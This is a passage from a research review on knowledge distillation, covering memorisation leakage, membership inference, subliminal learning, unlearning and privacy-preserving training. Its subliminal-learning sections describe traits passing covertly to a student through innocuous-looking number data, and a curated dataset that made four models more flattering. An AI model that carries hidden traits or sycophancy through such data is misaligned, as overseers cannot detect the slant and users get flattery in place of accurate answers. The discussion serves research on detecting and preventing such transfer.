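The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. The student could recite only 18 of these, or 0.9%. Nearly everything else the student memorised was easy material, such as repetitive text, that the teacher and the baseline had also memorised. Two other model families gave the same ranking.

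The student read all million passages during training, so this experiment did not test unstated knowledge. In a follow-up that comes closer, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised and distilled the same teacher into a new student. The teacher could recite 694 of the removed passages. The new student, trained on soft labels for the almost one million passages that remained, memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706.

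Luo (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, reports a similar result for teachers that had trained on a test's questions. Distillation removed most of the unfair advantage, but more of it remained when the student's training data differed more from the test.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the difference between hard and soft labels. Hard labels push a small model to give the next token a probability of 100%, even in a passage it has little capacity to learn, while soft labels let it spread probability over several tokens. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The teacher was very confident about the passages it had memorised, so its soft labels for them were almost the same as hard labels.

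Temperature may account for much of the rest. Suppose the teacher gives the right token 99% probability and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 1,000 others. At temperature 2, the right token's share falls to 24% and the others get 76%. Much of the student's training then goes into matching the unlikely tokens, which does little to help it recite. Borkar and colleagues did find that raising the temperature further reduced memorisation.

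### When the teacher writes out what it memorised

Borkar and colleagues also trained a student on hard labels, for which the teacher read the first 50 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 206. This student memorised about as many passages as the one trained on soft labels, but it shared 50 of the teacher's 1,955 memorised passages, about 2.7 times as many as the 18 shared by the soft-label student.

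The student could recite only 723 of the roughly 3,300 passages that the teacher had memorised by this test. The student's training data helps explain this leak, because it contained, word for word, every memorised passage that the teacher recited.

A worse case comes from machine translation. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on a teacher's translations of 12 to 48 million sentences, depending on the languages. The students exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations than baseline models of the same size that were trained directly on those human translations.

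Students were also more likely than baselines to complete a translation from only part of the source sentence. Given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago representation", with the part about football cut off, one student still wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that the models reproduced exactly, the share they could produce from three-quarters of the source or less was 57% higher for students than for baselines.

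The students' training data contained, on average, only 18.4% of the original translations, the ones the teacher reproduced. That makes the result surprising, but 18.4% is still a large amount of the original data. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment with hard labels, the teacher reproduced only about 0.33% of the original continuations by the 50-token test. The tasks also differ, because a source sentence largely determines its translation, much more than the start of a web page determines the rest.

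Dankers and Raunak's students reproduced very little of what the teacher had translated with low confidence, and on poor-quality sentence pairs they often translated better than the teacher. The teacher's output seems to have served partly as a cleaned-up version of the data, which made common patterns easier to learn, including some that the students then produced in the wrong place.

### Detecting what the teacher trained on

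Privacy researchers had earlier studied a narrower question, whether someone who has only the student can tell if a particular example was in the teacher's training data. Guessing this is called membership inference. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that it often works, even when the student has never seen any of the teacher's data.

Their attack needs many practice runs. The attacker trains about 100 models, half with the target example in the teacher's data and half without it, and records a score *s* for each, based on the model's logits. The scores of the two groups form two bell curves. For a new model, the attacker calculates

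$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the teacher trained on the example.

One target was a photograph of a red parrot. Using only the predictions for ten other images from the student's training set, the attack correctly identified whether the teacher had trained on the parrot in 73% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others showed objects of a similar red, and a teacher trained on the parrot scored these as slightly more bird-like.

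The student cannot reveal more about the teacher's data than the teacher's labels do, because those labels are its only source of information about that data. But Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation gave almost no protection for many examples.

An attacker using membership inference learns only whether the parrot was in the training data, and must already have the photograph to find out. A successful attack doesn't show that the student can describe the parrot. Membership inference is therefore a sensitive test for leakage of any kind, but a poor measure of how many facts a student has gained.

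### Opposite effects of temperature

Raising the temperature increased leakage in the experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová and by Jagielski and colleagues, but reduced it in those by Borkar and colleagues. These findings are compatible because the tests depend on different parts of the soft label.

To recite a passage, a model has to rank the right token first 50 times in a row. If it manages this 99% of the time at each position, independently, it will recite the whole passage 61% of the time. At 95%, the figure is 8%. Small errors at the top of the distribution are therefore enough to prevent recitation, and a high temperature shifts training away from the top. (The reduction also appeared when Borkar and colleagues allowed approximate matches, so the strictness of the test isn't the only reason for it.)

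Hidden labels and traces of the parrot are in the small probabilities, which a high temperature makes large enough for the student to learn.

The experiments also differ in the relative sizes of teacher and student. Behrens and Zdeborová mostly used teachers and students of the same size, while Borkar and colleagues' teacher had almost nine times as many parameters as its student. The smaller model may lack the capacity to store what the larger one memorised. Jagielski and colleagues also found more leakage when the student's examples resembled the teacher's.

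None of these tests includes an ordinary factual question. A student that cannot recite an encyclopedia article about the Danube might still be able to give the river's length. Borkar and colleagues' low figures are reassuring about copyright and privacy but are only weak evidence that a student has not picked up facts.

### A liking for cats

A stranger kind of leakage needs no soft labels and no related examples. Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025 under the name "subliminal learning", and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, covered the study for Live Science, with a headline about violent tendencies, but the standard experiment is about favourite animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure they took from it:

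1. The teacher gets a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling it that it loves cats.
2. It continues thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the remaining replies without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

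In many cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. In the original study, the effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it appeared for some animals with Qwen2.5-7B.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher then changes slightly to acquire some trait. If the student takes a small training step to imitate the teacher, that step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input.

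The proof is short for a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the table of how much each output responds to each weight on the chosen input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step of size *η* changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

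The last expression contains a squared length, which can't be negative, so the student's change never points away from the teacher's.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher acquired its trait when training raised the first weight by 0.1. On one input unrelated to the trait, the output is the sum of the two weights, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. Because both weights affect this output equally, training the student to match it raises each weight by 0.05. The student gains half of the teacher's change to the first weight from an input unrelated to the trait, along with a change to the second weight that the teacher never had.

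The theorem covers only the direction of a small step. It doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice, and *J*Δ may be close to zero if the trait barely affects the outputs on that input. The theorem also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. In two models with separate training histories, the five-thousandth weight of one has no particular relation to the five-thousandth weight of the other, so adding 0.1 to both could have entirely different effects.

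The experiments support this, at least for number sequences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the original finding was that teacher and student must share a base model, because a student with a different base model didn't learn the trait.

### How fragile is it?

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends heavily on how the student trains. They varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how flexible the learned correction to the weights is. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 adjustable numbers, a rank-64 correction has about 524,000, and full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million.

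The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. At much lower or higher ranks the effect faded, and with full fine-tuning it disappeared. The researchers suggest that at certain ranks, the student can't learn the teacher's digit frequencies separately and instead finds a shortcut that reproduces them together with the preference.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Students of a teacher with a preference for wolves were trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". At rank 32, they mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. Switching off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect.

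Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Later results suggest that this goes too far. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, don't respond to that paper directly, but they studied why some students fail to pick up a trait. They searched for the system prompt that best predicted the teacher's numbers. If *s*\* is the teacher's real prompt and *s* is a candidate, the average loss is

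$$L(s) = H + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where *H* is the unavoidable uncertainty in the teacher's own choices. The KL term is zero when the candidate is the real prompt, so with enough data the numbers identify it.

The search produced readable prompts, and 18 of 20 named the right animal. It also worked on data from models whose students had shown hardly any subliminal learning, so the number data contained the trait whether or not a student learned it. In two Llama models where the usual method had failed, subliminal learning appeared when the student's prompt included 16 random tokens, or when training changed only the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, without LoRA.

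LoRA is therefore one way to expose a student to the signal, and the failure of full fine-tuning in Nief and colleagues' tests doesn't show that the signal is absent. The dependence on LoRA offers little practical reassurance, since many developers use it, including Kietkajornrit and colleagues for their planning student.

### Preferences are easier to transmit than facts

A student picking up its teacher's favourite animal is weak evidence that it could also pick up the length of a river. In these experiments, the instruction to love cats is in the teacher's prompt whenever it writes a number, so it can bias every number slightly, and these biases add up over 10,000 replies. A river length stored in the teacher's weights presumably has almost no effect on how the teacher continues "145, 267, 389".

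A preference also takes very little information to specify. Picking one animal out of 12 takes less than four bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying a river's length in whole kilometres, up to 10,000, takes about 13 bits. The lengths of a thousand rivers would take about 13,000 bits, and the student would have to learn each length separately.

The signal is often too coarse to transmit even a specific preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested sets of 30 related traits, such as colours or cities, and measured how much each trait's probability rose. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". If facts transferred with similar imprecision, a student would learn that something is long,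 but not that it is 2,857 km long.

Amjith and colleagues found that the student sometimes picks up the topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. Students named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers if the teacher hated cats and 42% if the teacher loved them, compared with 8% before training. Students did learn the teacher's attitude to the colour crimson, which they named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

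Reinforcement learning can also pass preferences to a student, but the measured effects are small. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored what they wrote. The students never saw any text by the judge, but their preferences shifted towards its favourite animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, too little to show up clearly in the students' sampled answers.

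Some evidence suggests that a student might learn facts its training data never states. Amjith and colleagues cite research in which students subliminally learned to predict the outputs of a network with random weights. Those outputs are arbitrary, like facts, so the students learned more than a mood or a topic. Behrens and Zdeborová's GPT-2 students also learned thousands of arbitrary labels from a teacher that shared their starting weights. We therefore can't rule out that students can learn facts this way, particularly if the teacher supplies its full probabilities.

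### Teachers from another family

Most developers who distill from a commercial model train a student with a different base model, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Kim and Choi likewise detected no transfer when the judge and the student came from different model families.

That condition is sufficient for a small effect, but it may not be necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that the effect depended on compatible output heads and did not require closely matched starting weights. Output heads are the final layers that turn a network's internal activity into answers. Language models from different companies usually have different vocabularies and separately trained output layers, so they probably fail this weaker condition as well.

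Traits do pass between unrelated models when the training data has real content. Hu, Koyejo and Potts started with an existing set of 740,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers. They used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to pick the 25,000 that best agreed with an instruction to flatter the user. Training on this selection made four unrelated models more flattering. Each example looked harmless, but any capable language model could pick up a slight slant across thousands of ordinary answers, whatever its starting weights. They also mention other research in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of continuing sequences of numbers.

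Subliminal leakage from GPT-5.2 is unlikely in the student that learned to write plans. That student, Qwen3-8B, comes from a different company than its teacher and trained only on hard labels, with just 1,596 plans. The risk would be higher if the teacher were a fine-tuned copy of the student, as in Tang and Yang's experiments, or if Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-4B-Base, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

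Using a different base model does not prevent the student from learning information that any reader could infer from the plans. In the X Corp. example, GPT-5.2's plan began by checking whether Elon Musk was chief executive. If the teacher adds such checks only to doubtful questions, the check is a hint that Musk might not have the job, and a student could learn this from a plan that names nobody else.

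## How can facts be kept out of a student, and how can one check?

Kietkajornrit and colleagues print in full GPT-5.2's plan for the question "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?" The plan contains no date, duration or answer, but each of its five requests makes sense only under certain assumptions.

| Request | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
| Search for the CEO of X Corp, labeled "(company)" | X Corp. exists, is a company and has one chief executive |
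| Check whether result 1 is Elon Musk | Result 1 will be a name, and the same name means the same person |
| Search for the date Musk became CEO | Musk took the job at some point, and only once |
| Search for today's date | None about Musk or the company |
| Calculate the time between results 3 and 4 | Musk has held the job without a break |

The plan gives the student almost nothing that isn't already in the question. GPT-5.2 added only the word "company" and the decision to check the premise.

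A plan reveals more when the teacher puts a remembered fact into a search query, as search agents often do. The teacher's rules kept factual values out of the reasoning steps but didn't keep remembered names out of the queries. A program could catch most such cases by listing every name and number that appears in the plan but not in the question.

### Counting bits

A stricter filter limits what the teacher can write at all. Suppose it may only choose one of *K* fixed templates, such as "look up A, look up B, compare them". The information that a plan *P* can carry about the teacher's facts *F*, for someone who already has the question *Q*, is then

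$$I(P;F \mid Q) \le H(P \mid Q) \le \log_2 K$$

where *H*(*P* | *Q*) measures how hard the plan is to predict from the question alone. With 16 templates the limit is four bits. The real figure is usually much lower, because a question about which river is longer calls for a comparison whatever the lengths are.

The templates also have gaps that the teacher must fill. If it may only copy runs of consecutive words from the question, a nine-word question gives it 45 choices, so each gap can convey at most about 5.5 bits. The table compares the upper limits for different signals.

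| Signal | Most it could carry |
|---|---|
| One of 16 templates | 4 bits |
| The same, with two gaps copied from a nine-word question | 15 bits |
| A free eight-word query, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 106 bits |
| A soft label for one token, with 150,000 probabilities stored at 16 bits each | 2.4 million bits |

Real queries and soft labels carry far less information than these limits allow, because most of their content is predictable. Even so, a free query can easily contain a river's length, which takes about 13 bits, while a choice of template can't. The drawback of templates is that some questions won't fit any of them.

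A filter of this kind keeps out new facts but does not remove those the student learned in pre-training. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about two bits of facts per parameter. An eight-billion-parameter student could therefore hold up to 16 billion bits, about 2.5 million times as much as 1,596 template choices could add.

### Gaps where the facts would go

A teacher can also write out its reasoning and leave gaps for tools to fill. Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite correct answers in this form. One question asks where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The rewritten answer has three steps:

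1. Search Wikipedia for the film's director. Call the result *y*₁.
2. Extract a person's name from *y*₁. Call it *y*₂.
3. Search Wikipedia for where in New York *y*₂ is based. Call the result *y*₃.

The student trains on this text, which mentions neither the director, Adriana Trigiani, nor the answer, Greenwich Village. When it is used, the student writes the whole chain before any tool runs.

The main drawback is that many rewritten chains have to be thrown away. Gao and colleagues ran the tools on every chain and discarded those that failed. About 77% of the arithmetic chains passed, but only 16% of the Wikipedia ones did, because they had to retrieve exactly the right articles.

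On Natural Questions, a seven-billion-parameter student trained on the chains scored 38.7%. Another student, trained to write out the relevant Wikipedia articles and then the answer, scored 25.4%, below the 30.9% that the original model scored with a few examples in its prompt. Only the first student had a search tool, so its higher score may not be due to leaving facts out.

When a language model did the calculations instead of an equation solver, the student trained on solutions with gaps scored 35.0% on GSM8K, about the same as one trained on ordinary solutions (35.4%). It did better than that student on two sets of problems unlike its training material, scoring 51.5% against 46.9% and 77.4% against 73.4%. So the gaps seem to help a student generalize even without an equation solver, at least in arithmetic.

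For Wikipedia questions, though, Gao and colleagues trained a second model on the correct answers, and this model wrote the final answer from the completed chain. They kept facts out of only the planner's training text.

A successor, described by Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, replaces the numbers in the question as well, so that 12 and 2 become "in0" and "in1". Imitating a larger model's symbolic solutions taught students the format, but they often wrote equations that didn't match the problem. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, with one reward for the right answer and another for resembling the reference solution:

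$$r = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{d}{\ell}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of edits needed to turn the student's symbols into the reference, and *ℓ* is the length of the longer of the two. Imitation alone was not enough, which suggests that distilling abstract plans may require other training as well.

### Practice in invented worlds

Invented facts let a student practice on complete problems. A program called PhantomWiki generates fictional people with relatives, friends and hobbies, fills in templates to produce an article about each, and creates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" It derives the answers by logic. A teacher's knowledge can't leak into this material because no teacher writes any of it.

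In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave small models the articles along with each question and rewarded correct answers. After 10,000 questions, Qwen3-0.6B's scores on real questions had risen by 56% to 131%. Part of Qwen2.5-1.5B's improvement came from learning to format its answers correctly, but rewarding format alone did little for the Qwen3 models.

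Imitation worked less well. Kabra and colleagues trained two models on worked solutions to computer-generated arithmetic problems, then tested them on HotpotQA, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one.

| Student | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

They conclude that imitation fails to teach models to combine facts, but arithmetic solutions that a program wrote to a template are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They didn't try imitating worked solutions to the PhantomWiki questions, or a teacher's own reasoning. Yu and colleagues' students improved at mathematics after copying a teacher's traces about science, so more varied traces might transfer better. A natural next experiment would be to train a student on a strong teacher's reasoning traces about PhantomWiki's people.

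*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), a later study, put the invented articles behind a search engine and trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 55,000 questions. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over six search benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 48.4. Training on real questions worked better for tests based on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but for the Qwen models, training on the invented worlds worked at least as well on tests based on newer articles.

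Two of the tests contain the same questions, one with real names and the other with invented ones. A model that scores higher on the real version is probably relying partly on memory. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was 8 points before training, 11 after training on real questions and 0 after training in invented worlds. But subtracting the scores for all four models shows that the gap closed only in the Qwen models.

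| Model | Gap before | Gap after invented worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Even a gap of zero means only that memorized facts no longer help the model when it has a search engine. They may all still be in its weights.

Invented worlds cost almost nothing to generate, but they can teach models bad habits. When Kabra and colleagues added questions with several conditions, such as one about a friend who likes reading, the models learned to paste the whole question into one search. This worked in the invented world because a rare combination of details led straight to the right article, but it made the models worse at real questions.

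### Facts in an outside store

To keep facts out of the weights from the beginning, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed pre-training itself. Their example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth. A model needs to know that people are born on a date, in a place and to a mother, but it doesn't need to store Napoleon's date, place and mother. The method has four steps:

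1. GPT-4o marks up 1,000 documents with lookups, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value (Napoleon, date of birth, August 15, 1769).
2. Smaller models learn from these and mark up a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens. The values go into a database of 54.6 million facts.
3. A new model trains on the marked-up text, with loss masking over the values that the database returns.
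4. In use, the model writes a lookup and the software inserts the value.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a closed-book test of the model, with the database switched off. The table gives results for their 382-million-parameter model. FactScore is the share of claims in short biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx tests whether the model can fill in a missing word in a factual sentence.

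| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Lookup model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Lookup model, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |

The lookup model scores 19 to 20 points lower on each test when its database is switched off. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the facts are not in its weights, though they acknowledge that some knowledge remains. The better comparison is with the ordinary model, which never had a database. Without its database, the lookup model scores only 1.2 points lower than the ordinary model on one test and 13.5 points lower on the other, so it seems to have kept many facts in its weights. The 38.5% may not all come from memory, since some missing words are easy to guess.

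Deleting facts worked better. TOFU is a benchmark about 200 invented authors. After 5% of its material was deleted from the database, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those authors, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer.

The method requires a new pre-training run, so it can't be used by anyone starting from a finished model such as Qwen3-8B. It also covers only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. *KARLA* describes a later method that generates the training material from an existing database of this kind.

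### A teacher that has forgotten

Machine unlearning means trying to remove something a model has already learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why it is hard to tell whether the removal has worked. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

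The bilingual model seemed, from its outputs, to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. So the oracle's outputs had passed on no Korean, and the bilingual model had kept its knowledge of the language in its original weights.

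In practice nobody has an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a fresh student with forward KL. One of their unlearning methods makes the model's predictions on the unwanted material as uniform as possible. Forward KL is good at transferring facts that a teacher predicts confidently, but this teacher no longer made confident predictions about the unwanted material.

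Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights partially and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. When *α* and *β* are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Raising *α* slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, the method produced a student that resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing.

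The results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods involved a similar trade-off. They suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its original pre-training.

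Unlearning needs examples of what to remove, so it suits removing a language or a dangerous subject. But no one could list every fact a model knows, and trying to remove facts broadly might damage the teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that a student distilled from a teacher with badly damaged general abilities also lost general knowledge, and didn't properly unlearn the target material. If the unwanted facts come from known training examples, *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) offers a more exact method, which divides the training so that deleting an example from a teacher's data requires retraining only part of the student.

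### Noisy votes

Privacy research offers a mathematical guarantee, although for a narrower goal. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, in 2017. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Divide the private data so that each person's records are in only one part.
2. Train a separate teacher on each part.
3. Have the teachers vote on labels for public examples, and add random noise to the vote.
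4. Train the student on the public examples with these labels.

Suppose 90 of 100 teachers label a scan "benign" and 10 "malignant". Changing one patient's records can change at most one teacher's vote, so the count becomes 89 to 11 at worst. If each count gets noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/*ε*, then for any outcome *S*

$$\Pr(S \mid \text{data}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(S \mid \text{data with one patient changed})$$

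With *ε* = 0.2, the typical noise is about ten votes and the factor is 1.22. "Benign" still wins almost every time, but the label reveals very little about any one patient.

The privacy guarantee weakens with every label. Simply adding up *ε* over 1,000 labels gives 200, which offers no protection. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), later versions reduce the privacy loss with Gaussian noise, tighter accounting and a rule that skips examples on which the teachers disagree. Training so many teachers still takes a lot of compute.

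PATE hides only what a single part of the data contains, so a low privacy loss doesn't keep out widely known facts. If all 100 parts of the data mention that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, all 100 teachers will agree on it and the student will learn it.

Recent work on text shows how far apart the two goals are. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, trained 128 versions of GPT-2, with each private record in exactly half of them, and had the versions vote on every token. One version, chosen at random, is the secret. If each token may reveal at most *b* about it, then *T* tokens reveal at most *bT*, and someone guessing whether a record was in that version's data succeeds with probability at most

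$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}$$

With *b* = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, that is 51.08%, barely above the 50% of a coin toss. The system kept about 74% of the benefit of training on the private text. The researchers also planted a "canary", a string they forced some versions to memorize. At one setting, an attacker could learn nothing measurable about whether the secret version had memorized the string, but the system still produced it about as often as before.

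### An audit

None of these methods makes it safe to assume that a student has learned no facts from its teacher. Four tests could help check whether a student trained on plans has learned any.

The simplest way to check whether a student has learned facts is to give it a closed-book test before and after training. Suppose the test has 2,000 questions and, by chance, 40 answers change from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The standard error of the change in score is then (√80)/2,000, or about 0.45 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a real gain of 1.3 points or more.

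The second test plants made-up facts that the student could not already know. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes how to have a language model invent countries and capitals, such as Fyldros and Nolvar. Researchers would teach the teacher 500 such pairs, then have it write plans for questions that depend on them. For a question about the population of Fyldros's capital, it might write a search for "population of Nolvar", and a student could learn the capital from that. If the student then got none of the 500 capitals right, its true rate of correct answers would probably be below 3/500, or 0.6%. Testing the student on another 500 pairs that the teacher never saw would show how often it guesses correctly. Teaching the teacher false claims about real things, such as an outdated figure for the length of the Rhine, would test whether its errors can replace what the student already knows.

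The third test is to train a control student on the teacher's answers to the same questions, for the same number of updates. If the control doesn't learn the planted capitals either, the training may have been too short to teach any facts, and the experiment can't show that plans keep them out. This is a real possibility with only 1,596 examples, since Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly.

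Finally, brief retraining can reveal knowledge that a student has but doesn't show. The researchers would train the student on all 1,000 invented pairs and compare how fast it learns the two halves. If it learns the teacher's 500 faster than the other 500, it had already picked up something about them. As in Lee and colleagues' tests, they should try several learning rates and report the one that recovers the most knowledge.

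Researchers have run each of these tests in some form, but mostly for other purposes.

| Test | Who has run something like it |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | Zhao and colleagues, with the database off; He and colleagues, before and after mid-training |
| Planted facts | Tang and Yang, with random tables; Zhao and colleagues, with invented authors |
| Control student | Gao and colleagues, with ordinary solutions; Kabra and colleagues, with real questions |
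| Brief retraining | Lee and colleagues |

The control students in the third row show which training gave better answers, but they don't show which training left more facts in the weights. Tang and Yang came closest to a full audit, since they planted facts, tested for them without providing documents, and included a control teacher. But they studied on-policy distillation rather than training on plans, and they didn't try to recover hidden knowledge by retraining.

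Kietkajornrit and colleagues ran none of the four checks on their planner and relied on reading its plans. An audit would take little compute by the standards of this research, because they trained the student on a single graphics card. Planting facts would be harder, because their teacher was GPT-5.2, whose weights are not public. The researchers would have to put the invented capitals in its prompt or switch to an open teacher that they could train.

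## Can a model reason well while knowing little?

Even if Kietkajornrit and colleagues' planner passed all four tests, it would still have the facts that Qwen3-8B learned in pre-training. Some people in the field would rather start with a model that stores few facts, reasons well and looks up the rest.

In *A Technique of Pure Reason* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Boris the Brave proposed a "pure-reasoner model" that would reason well while knowing little. It would get its facts from search tools, or from another model that knows more but reasons less well. The essay suggests distillation as one way to build it, if developers can find a form of training that keeps the reasoning and loses the memorized facts.

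Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described a similar ideal at a conference on June 2. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) quotes him as wanting "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every imaginable tool. Altman called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous", but added that OpenAI was not about to release such a model.

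The usual name for the idea, "cognitive core", comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition, "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model picks up knowledge and becomes intelligent during pre-training, and that the two are unrelated. He wants to remove some of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving, and guesses that a billion parameters could be enough.

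The proposal depends on three claims: that facts take up much of a model's capacity, that reasoning can work without most of them, and that a search tool can supply the facts the model lacks.

### How much room do facts take up?

Boris the Brave writes that most of a model's parameters are thought to store facts, but cites no measurement. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store in total. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each sequence takes 704. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only from memory. If the model gives sequence *x*<sub>i</sub> the probability *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), the amount it has memorized from *N* sequences is

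$$M = 704N + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i)$$

The total memorized is zero bits for a model that guesses and 704*N* bits for one that remembers all *N* sequences. As the researchers added sequences, the total rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Overall, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with twice as many bits raised this limit by only 9%.

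At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a big extrapolation, because the largest model in the test had 20 million parameters. The rate also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels instead of random text, which gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits.

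All of these are limits on storage. We can't use them to work out how much of a real model holds facts, but we can roughly compare them with the database of 54.6 million facts that Zhao and colleagues extracted from Wikipedia. If each fact takes 100 bits, which is a guess, the whole database needs about 5.5 billion bits.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity of an eight-billion-parameter model | Share needed for the database |
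|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 billion bits (0.8 GB) | 87% |
| 2 | 16 billion bits (2 GB) | 34% |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) | 19% |

So facts could easily take up a substantial part of a small model, but these measurements don't show that they take up most of it. Karpathy's billion-parameter core would have to leave out at least a third of the database, even at 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Can reasoning be separated from memory?

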